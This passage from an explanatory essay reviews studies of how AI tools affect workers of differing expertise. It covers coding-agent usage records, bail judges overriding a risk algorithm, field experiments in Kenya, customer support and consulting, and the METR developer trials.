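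Selective reporting can also make AI look better than it is. Feng and colleagues complain that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics usually present only the successes and omit the hours spent on wrong proofs and on searches for earlier solutions. For that reason, they published their 137 failures. Few developers publish a full count like this, and without one outsiders can't calculate a tool's precision, let alone find out who gained from it.

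## Usage records: coding agents and bail judges

Companies that run AI tools have fuller records of their users than curl's maintainers have of the people who send them bug reports. These companies can see what each user asked for, what the software did and often how the work ended. Courts also record the risk scores judges receive and their decisions.

### Four hundred thousand coding sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files, runs commands and works through tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and the agent takes around ten actions in response to each. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do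 it.

To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts instead of researchers and rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. It measures expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. The scale is meant to measure domain expertise rather than coding skill.

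The model also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. For a *verified success*, the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was strong evidence of a problem, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

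The table compares sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and users from the same broad occupation group.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
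| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain comes from moving from novice to intermediate. Someone with a working grasp of the subject does almost as well as an expert, and reaching that level takes far less time than mastery.

A background in software matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure, which includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success. This may be because they are used to delegating, or because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

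### Two ratings from one transcript

The biggest weakness of these results is that the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to look confused, so success may raise the expertise rating as well as result from expertise. Testing also affects both ratings, because asking Claude to run tests makes a user look expert and passing tests are evidence of success. A novice who gets a working program and closes the window without testing or saving it may have succeeded just as well, but doesn't count as a verified success.

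This may be why the gap is so much wider on the strict measure, where intermediate and expert users succeed about twice as often as novices. But some of their advantage is probably real, because novices also do worse on partial success and abandon more of their troubled sessions, and neither result depends on hard evidence of success.

Experts also hit trouble less often, and their troubled sessions have about twice the estimated value of novices', so their problems are probably harder. Anthropic suggests that this explains part of the gap in recovery rates. But harder problems should make recovery less common, so it seems more likely that the gap understates the experts' advantage.

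All the sessions used Claude, so even a perfect measure of success would not show who gained more from it. For example, novices gained more if they would have finished 1% of these tasks without Claude and experts 25%, but experts gained more if neither group could have finished any, and the records are consistent with both cases.

It is also unclear how much of the experts' advantage comes from screening, because the expertise rating combines two skills. Experts may be better at recognising bad code, or they may give better instructions and so get less of it. In the screening model, better instructions raise precision, while better screening catches more of the remaining false positives.

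Experts get more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt leads to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work experts bring. After Anthropic controlled for the type of task, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

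Anthropic sells the tool and chose the measures, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic holds the transcripts. It checked some of the model's ratings against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. The ratings also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but the sessions may be too long and complex for people to produce reliable ratings for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened after the sessions, including whether anyone used the code.

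### Finding AI-written code on GitHub

Public code avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can study it and the work is recorded whether or not AI helped, but it is hard to tell which code AI wrote. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code. They took functions, or self-contained blocks of code, that people had written before good AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the two versions apart. Given one function of each kind, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

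The final version, published in *Science* as Daniotti (2026), applied the classifier to 5 million functions written by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024. The functions came from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

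The 2025 preprint predicted that this difference in use would narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers. The *Science* version estimated the effect on each group's output, and its results suggest the opposite. It compared each developer's commits (saved changes to a project) across quarters. Moving from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. The rise was 6.2% among senior developers and not statistically significant among early-career developers. Only senior developers became more likely to try new combinations of software libraries (ready-made packages of code).

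Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot mistakes in it. This is the screening explanation, but the researchers observed only finished code, not developers checking it. The comparison also can't establish cause, because developers may turn to AI in quarters when they have a lot of code to write, and seniors may do this more than juniors.

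Commit counts are also a poor measure of value and may miss what juniors gain. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied the open-source projects of listed US companies around the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that AI had made routine coding a weaker sign of ability, so juniors with careers to build moved to more creative work.

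Experienced developers don't always gain either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI slowed them down. The next section covers this trial.

### Who accepts an agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor, a code editor that gained an agent in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises his results, which cover 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. To estimate the effect on output, he compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that didn't. After the agent became the default way to generate code, the organisations with access merged 39% more changes into their software each week. In the following six months,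 they didn't have to undo significantly more changes than before.

More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. One standard deviation of work experience (6.6 years) was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. Less experienced developers, however, were more likely to accept suggestions from the older autocomplete feature, which proposes the next few words or lines as a programmer types.

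A high acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions were good or that the user wasn't careful, so it is weak support for reading the first result as complementarity or the second as levelling. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they were unlikely to have been better judges of code. They may have asked for simpler things, or missed faults that an engineer would have caught.

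In nearly two thirds of the opening messages in Sarkar's data, users asked the agent to implement code, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan first for each additional standard deviation of experience. People who planned first also accepted more of the code. This fits the idea that experience helps users say what they want, so the agent's suggestions are better before users start screening them.

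The data came from Cursor's users, and Sarkar later worked with the company on a second study, which Melas-Kyriazi describes on Cursor's website in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. At 500 companies, messages about reviewing code rose by 51% between July 2025 and March 2026, as much better models arrived. Melas-Kyriazi sees this as a sign that developers' work is shifting towards managing AI's output. But overall use of the tool rose by 44%, so reviewing took up only a slightly larger share of it.

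### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

None of these records shows directly how novices would have done without AI. Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gives more direct evidence, because it took the tool away from people regardless of their ability or workload. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If output rose by 2% in Italy and fell by 1% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be a rise of 3 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a shared public holiday.

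After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced users there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT had apparently been helping the experienced users and holding back the others. This is the only result among these coding records that suggests AI leaves novices worse off, and it doesn't rely on a model to classify who is an expert.

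The effect was short-lived, however, and may have had little to do with false positives. Novices might have been spending working hours experimenting with a new chatbot and gone back to coding when they lost access. Some users could also have evaded the ban or switched to another AI tool. The chatbot dated from early 2023 and, unlike the agents in the Claude Code study, could not run or test the code it wrote.

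### More code, but not much more software

All these studies measure intermediate steps in producing useful software, and a gain at one step may not lead to more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also tracks software releases and app use. According to MIT Sloan, its data cover more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose much less. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

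Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. Human work, presumably including checking, therefore remains necessary as AI output grows, much as curl's maintainers found. The estimate doesn't separate strong developers from weak ones, so it can't show whose effort is the bottleneck.

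### Judges who overrule a risk score

The coding records rarely show whether a user was right to reject a suggestion. Bail decisions are more informative, because the law gives judges one aim and the courts record how often the judges achieve it.

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk from facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness. They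 usually decided before speaking to the defendant.

Judges could overrule the algorithm and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Angelova and colleagues evaluated these overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. Suppose also that the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, and 14 of them would have committed misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The judge's disagreements with the algorithm then raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. The release rates have to match because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct, even if her judgment is poor. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the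 same order gets a difference of zero.

The judge will have detained some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Other judges' decisions help to estimate this, because the court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges on a given shift, so they dealt with similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% see misconduct rates of 14%, 16% and 17%. The rate rises because the more lenient judges release people whom others consider risky. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, which is an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate if it released everybody below that score. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many different scores so that they could estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's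 release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The other 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them.

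The judges were professionals doing their job, so professional status doesn't guarantee good screening. Long service doesn't either, since the better and worse judges had similar years of experience. The harm came from most judges rejecting advice that was better than their own judgment, not from accepting false positives.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent offences, only missed court dates, or a measure weighted by the cost to society. This is evidence against the explanation that judges only appear to override badly because they are pursuing another aim, such as preventing violent crime. The results were also similar for defendants of different races and ages and for charges of different severity.

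### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm did not use.

To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own behaviour, so the other information they considered made their decisions more accurate. The worse judges did worse than the model of theirs, so for them the extra information was mostly noise.

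Some of that noise is identifiable. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating risk factors in the report, which predict more. They also released fewer people after hearing that a defendant in an unrelated case had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods of such news, with no such drop among the better judges.

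In a survey, the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The only clear difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but there were so few of them that this may not hold elsewhere.

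Judges also get poor feedback. They may hear about it when a defendant they released commits a crime, but they can't find out whether a defendant they detained would have been safe to release. A mechanic who replaces the wrong part finds out when the engine doesn't start, so she probably learns more from experience than a bail judge does.

All 62 judges had the algorithm's scores, so the study can't show how much the scores helped them. A judge who overrules the algorithm badly in 18% of cases may still decide better than she would without it. The results show that a rule against overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse, so the right amount of discretion depends on the judge.

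Other professions offer similar examples, several of which Angelova and colleagues cite. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. Abaluck and co-authors found that most departures from medical guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

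Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts the algorithm doesn't use are worth considering when setting bail, such as a defendant's ability to pay. The weaker judges already had those facts, so the training would have to change how they weigh information.

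## Field experiments: when AI help widens or narrows the gap between workers

Unlike the bail study, which had no comparison group of judges without the algorithm's scores, in field experiments researchers give a tool to only some of the workers, usually at random. In these experiments, AI help has widened the gap between workers in some jobs (complementarity) and narrowed it in others (levelling).

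### Business advice in Kenya

The best field evidence for complementarity comes from business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) recruited 640 owners of farms, food stalls, clothing shops and other small businesses through online advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners were 26 on average, and more than half had finished college. Their average profit was about 19,600 shillings ($140) a month.

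The study ran from May to November 2023. For roughly the last twelve weeks, half of the owners could send questions to an AI adviser on WhatsApp, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. The adviser used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with instructions to give practical advice to Kenyans with limited resources. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the owner could reply with a number to get more detail. The researchers warned the owners that some advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about what to adopt. The other half of the owners got links to free training guides, which they apparently ignored.

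The owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and month in three surveys before the AI adviser became available and four afterwards. The researchers combined these figures into a single index. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. The researchers then split the owners by whether their businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the experiment. With AI, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The two effects differed by just over 0.20 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of results among businesses.

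The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain. Otis and colleagues corrected for having tested several results at once, which makes a fluke more likely. After that correction, a gap this large between the two halves would arise by chance about 2% of the time if AI had the same effect on both. The figure is also 2% for the weaker owners' loss, but 9% for the stronger owners' gain, which is above the usual limit of 5%.

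The experiment therefore supports the stronger claim that AI help leaves weaker performers worse off. The gap was nearly 0.25 SD in an earlier preprint, so the estimate has shrunk a little, but the pattern is the same.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found little sign that the weaker owners used the adviser less or asked it different questions. Among those who used it, the median weaker owner sent nine messages and the median stronger owner sent eight, and the median owner in each half received 15 suggestions. Two people read all 4,810 messages and picked out 1,450 business questions that were clear enough to classify. GPT-4 then sorted the questions and answers into topics such as marketing, finance and livestock, and the mix was much the same for both halves.

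This rules out an explanation that still circulates. ICTworks, a website about technology in poorer countries, blamed the losses partly on a mismatch between the advice weaker owners needed and the advice they got. The suggestion that weaker owners asked harder questions appeared in early drafts of the paper but not in the journal version.

The stronger and weaker owners differed in what they did next. In the later surveys, they described any new products, services or strategies in their own words, and the researchers searched these descriptions for mentions of discounts and advertising. In the weaker half, 41% of owners without AI mentioned one or the other, and access to the adviser raised this by 12 percentage points. In the stronger half, access had no clear effect on such mentions. Stronger owners with AI did use more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests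 changes specific to their own businesses. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes, for example, an internet café owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

Two conversations in the paper's appendix illustrate the difference. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell and got five ideas: tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners, and other dairy products. The seller chose dairy, struggled to find a reliable supplier, and later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked. The owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, from the stronger half, challenged the advice, objecting that unusual dishes would cost more than local customers could pay and that passing travellers' opinions were a poor guide to what regulars wanted. The owner tried some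 special meals, earned a fair return, and only then asked about changing the whole menu.

### How well the explanation holds up

Because the researchers assigned the adviser at random, the different effects on the two halves are credible. The explanation for them is less certain, because the researchers did not randomise which suggestions the owners acted on or measure whether any particular suggestion was good. Their chart of good and bad advice illustrates the idea but is not based on data.

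Generic advice to discount or advertise is also unlikely to explain the whole loss among weaker owners. The adviser led about 12 more in every 100 of them to mention discounts or advertising. If the businesses of those 12 alone accounted for the average loss of nearly 10%, each would have had to shrink by about 80%. Some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

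Discounts and advertising were not clearly a mistake, either. Without AI, 55% of stronger owners mentioned them, about the same share as weaker owners with AI. The adviser may have led weaker owners to adopt tactics that suit businesses with higher margins. Advertising also costs money immediately but may bring in customers only later, and the experiment ended after about three months.

It is also unclear how much of what the weaker owners did came from the adviser. Fewer than 3% of them mentioned AI when they described their changes, compared with 11% of the stronger owners. Otis and colleagues have better evidence that a word in the advice someone received was more likely to appear in that person's description of changes, even after controlling for the words in the question. This held for both groups, though the link was somewhat closer among the stronger owners.

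Past profit is an imperfect measure of judgment, because a business that is doing well also has more cash to try things with and can survive a mistake more easily. The researchers' seven planned sets of survey questions on possible explanations, such as management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. Skill with AI doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the adviser's effect was not detectably different for the 36% of owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". That is a reasonable interpretation, although the experiment grouped owners by income rather than expertise.

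### Customer support, where novices gain most

The usual counterexample is a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 agents who provided technical support to businesses. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first.

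The assistant suggested questions to ask and ways to explain the answer. According to Leigh's (2026) summary of the results in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour overall, and the less skilled and less experienced ones about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

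The assistant had learned from millions of earlier conversations, including those of the company's best agents. Its suggestions passed on their methods to everyone else, but mostly told the best agents to do what they already did. A bad suggestion did little damage because the agent could read it in seconds and write something else, and the customer's next message soon showed whether an answer had helped.

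A randomised experiment in China also found that AI help narrowed the gap between workers, but partly because it harmed the best ones. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place on Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, where two of the researchers work. Alibaba gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant, based on its own Qwen models, that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution as text the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with access finished chats faster and received better ratings. But their customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversation more than the solution.

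Agents with low ratings before the experiment gained most. In the top fifth, ratings fell, more customers came back with the same problem, and more contacted the company again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues don't attribute this to bad suggestions. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and when the top agents used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and replied more slowly. The tool had probably disrupted a routine that already worked well. These experts could presumably recognise a bad suggestion, but that didn't stop them from losing track of a conversation.

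Formal education may also matter less with AI. Leigh describes an experiment in which Guillermo Cruces and co-authors gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem like those people face at work. Without AI, people with more education did substantially better. AI removed about three quarters of the difference.

### Consultants on an easy task and a hard one

None of these experiments varied how good the AI was. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) came close by using one set of tasks that GPT-4 did well and another that it did badly. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to one of the two sets. Within each set, some consultants worked without AI, some had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short training in using it. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to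 measure their skill.

For the easy set, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with it and 5.9 with AI and training. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster.

Among consultants who had AI, those who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more than those in the top half. People usually cite this as evidence that AI narrows the gap, but the published comparison doesn't include consultants without AI. A consultant who normally scores 5 may get 4 on a bad day, and will probably do better on the next task with or without help. Some of the weaker half's extra improvement would have happened anyway. First-task scores also predicted later scores rather poorly, which makes this problem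 worse. AI probably did narrow the gap, since GPT-4 wrote much of everyone's text, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

For the hard task, the other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. Anyone who simply pasted the material into GPT-4 got the wrong recommendation. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% were right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training.

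Training in how to use the tool thus didn't help people spot its mistake, and may have made things worse, although the difference between 71% and 60% could be chance. Other graders, who did not know the solution, rated the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. Those from AI users scored higher even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the false positives.

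All these consultants were working in their own field, and BCG hires only about 1% of applicants. Yet many accepted a false positive on a task that most of their colleagues solved without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't report whether the stronger consultants rejected it more often than the weaker ones, so the hard task doesn't show complementarity. The result also comes from a single problem, which the researchers picked because the AI failed at it.

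### Apprentices working beyond their training

If a novice can't judge AI output, the problem should be worst on work they haven't been taught to do. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. German apprentices all follow the same national curriculum, so the researchers could set one task it covered and two it didn't, which required the skills of a junior software or network engineer. Randomly chosen apprentices had ChatGPT Pro accounts, and the rest worked without the internet, as in an exam.

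Access to AI roughly doubled scores, raising them by 26 to 31 percentage points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum and by up to 44 points on the one within it. This was partly because more apprentices attempted the tasks they would otherwise have found hardest, but among those who submitted an answer, apprentices with AI also scored higher.

After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about it without help. Those who had used AI understood the material at least as well as the others. Brosch and colleagues compare this with the customer-support study, in which agents remained more productive even while the assistant was out of service. At least some novices seem to learn from good suggestions rather than just copy them.

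The experiment shows that people can gain a lot from AI on work they have not learned to do, which weakens the harsh version of the claim. It doesn't show that they gain more than experts, because no experts took part. The largest gain came on the task within the curriculum, where the apprentices knew most, so domain knowledge may still have helped. Gains did not vary systematically with the apprentices' prior schooling, but were generally larger among those who rated themselves good at using AI, unlike in Kenya.

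The exam conditions make AI look more helpful than it would be at work, where an apprentice could at least search the web. The apprentices also lost only points for a wrong answer. In a real company, a badly configured network could do far more damage, and somebody would have to find the fault.

### Experienced developers who slowed down

Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, by contrast studied highly experienced developers. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the study, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

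The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Over 246 tasks, it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting savings of almost 40%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Together with writing prompts, this took more time than the developers saved on coding and looking things up.

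Suppose each attempt with AI takes 15 minutes to prompt, wait for and check, and a usable result saves 30 minutes of coding. The attempt is worth making only if the AI succeeds more than half the time. At 44%, the developer loses almost two minutes per attempt on average. The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so these developers could screen the AI's output well enough. They were free to ignore the AI on any task, but they kept using it because they thought it was saving them time. Their loss depended on that mistaken belief, as the novice's loss depends on overrating his own screening.

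The trial had no novices for comparison, but Becker and colleagues found a greater slowdown on tasks the developers knew better. The developers often relied on unwritten project knowledge that the AI did not have. The greater slowdown on familiar tasks is the opposite of what complementarity predicts, but the sample was small and the researchers caution against relying on any one such comparison.

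The result was soon out of date. METR (2026) reports on a follow-up that started in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

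METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. These are the tasks on which AI helps most. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It concludes that developers were likely to be faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

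### Comparing the studies

If false positives explain who gains, three features should matter. Weaker workers should do best when most suggestions are good, a wrong one does little harm, and they quickly find out that it is wrong. Experts should have the advantage under the opposite conditions. The table lists these features for each study. Most of the entries for precision are judgments, because few of the researchers measured it.

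| Workers | AI | Precision | Cost of a wrong suggestion | Feedback | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan business owners | GPT-4, 2023 | Mixed | Lost income | Weeks or longer | Stronger half probably gained; weaker half lost |
| Technical support agents | Early GPT model | Apparently high | Minutes | Within the chat | Mostly novices |
| Taobao support agents | Qwen, from 2023 | Apparently high | Minutes | Minutes to days | Weaker agents; service by the top fifth got worse |
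| Consultants, shoe launch | GPT-4, April 2023 | High | A lower grade | After the task | Everyone, the weaker half probably more |
| Consultants, brand choice | GPT-4, April 2023 | Low, by design | A wrong recommendation | After the task | Nobody, on accuracy |
| IT apprentices | ChatGPT Pro | High | Lost points | After the task | Novices; no experts took part |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Under 44% accepted | Time to check and rewrite | Minutes to days | Nobody, on speed |
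| Experienced developers, from August 2025 | Newer coding agents | Not measured | Time to check and rewrite | Minutes to days | Probably most, by an unknown amount |

Precision explains fairly well whether AI helps at all. The best evidence comes from the consultants, because the firm, the model and the kind of worker were the same for both sets of tasks. AI raised the quality of their work on tasks where its output was good and lowered their accuracy on tasks where its output was bad.

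It is harder to say whether precision also explains *who* gains. The studies of support agents, apprentices and consultants launching a shoe fit the prediction that high precision removes the expert's advantage. The Kenya study fits the other half of the pattern, with mixed advice, real losses and slow feedback. But it is the only study in the table in which stronger workers gained more, and it also differs from the rest in country, type of work and how the researchers measured success. A single study with all three features can't show which of them matters, or whether any does.

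Several results don't fit. Taobao's best agents got worse even though mistakes did little harm and customers complained within minutes. The AI's suggestions had low precision on the hard consulting task, yet there is no sign that expertise protected anyone. The METR developers also received low-precision suggestions, and they lost time despite their great expertise. Outside these experiments, senior programmers on GitHub appeared to gain more from AI than juniors did, even though programmers can often test code within minutes.

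A fourth feature, what a person would have done without the suggestion, may explain more than the other three. A new support agent has to tell the customer something, and an apprentice has to hand in an answer. If their own attempt would be poor, even a mediocre suggestion is an improvement. When someone can leave a working business alone, as the milk seller could, a suggestion has to be good to be worth acting on, and a person who can't tell whether it is good is better off doing nothing. The METR developers also had a good alternative, since they knew the project thoroughly and could write the code themselves.

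This also fits the apprentice in the opening example. The app's list lost him money if he would have called a specialist without it, and saved him money if he would have replaced parts blindly. But this explanation came after the fact, and none of the researchers tested it. They could test it by giving two groups of novices the same suggestions and letting only one group decline to act.

### How much the models have changed

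Most of these results come from old models. The technical support assistant predates ChatGPT, and the Kenyan owners and the consultants used GPT-4 in 2023. The METR developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. By July 2026, newer AI tools were finding so many real flaws in curl that its maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected that some later model would do their hard task easily, and one very probably can now, since the task required little more than reading a spreadsheet and some interview notes together. The developers' slowdown was probably gone within a year. In both cases the AI failed at something that a more capable model can do with the same information.

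The Kenyan result may last longer, because much of the information needed to judge a suggestion was not in the conversation. Even a better model can't predict whether people on one street in Nairobi will buy yoghurt from a milk seller without the relevant facts. The researchers suggest giving the adviser each business's accounts and details of its competitors, so that it can filter out generic advice itself. Holtz also mentions some evidence that human coaches can help owners choose among suggestions. He estimates that the adviser costs only a few dollars per person to run, so a coach would cost far more.

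## Controlled experiments: accepting or rejecting a single AI recommendation

The Kenya researchers knew what the AI adviser had suggested, but had to infer from later surveys which suggestions the owners had acted on. In a controlled experiment, researchers can record a person's unaided answer, the AI's recommendation and the person's final answer. They can then measure how good people are at a task separately from how well they use advice about it.

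### Guessing ages from photographs

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were aged 23 to 26. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs, and the rest never saw one. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its estimates were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the faces it gave a 70% chance of being over 21 were over 21. *Management Science* has since accepted the study as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, with the same conclusions. The figures below come from the working paper.

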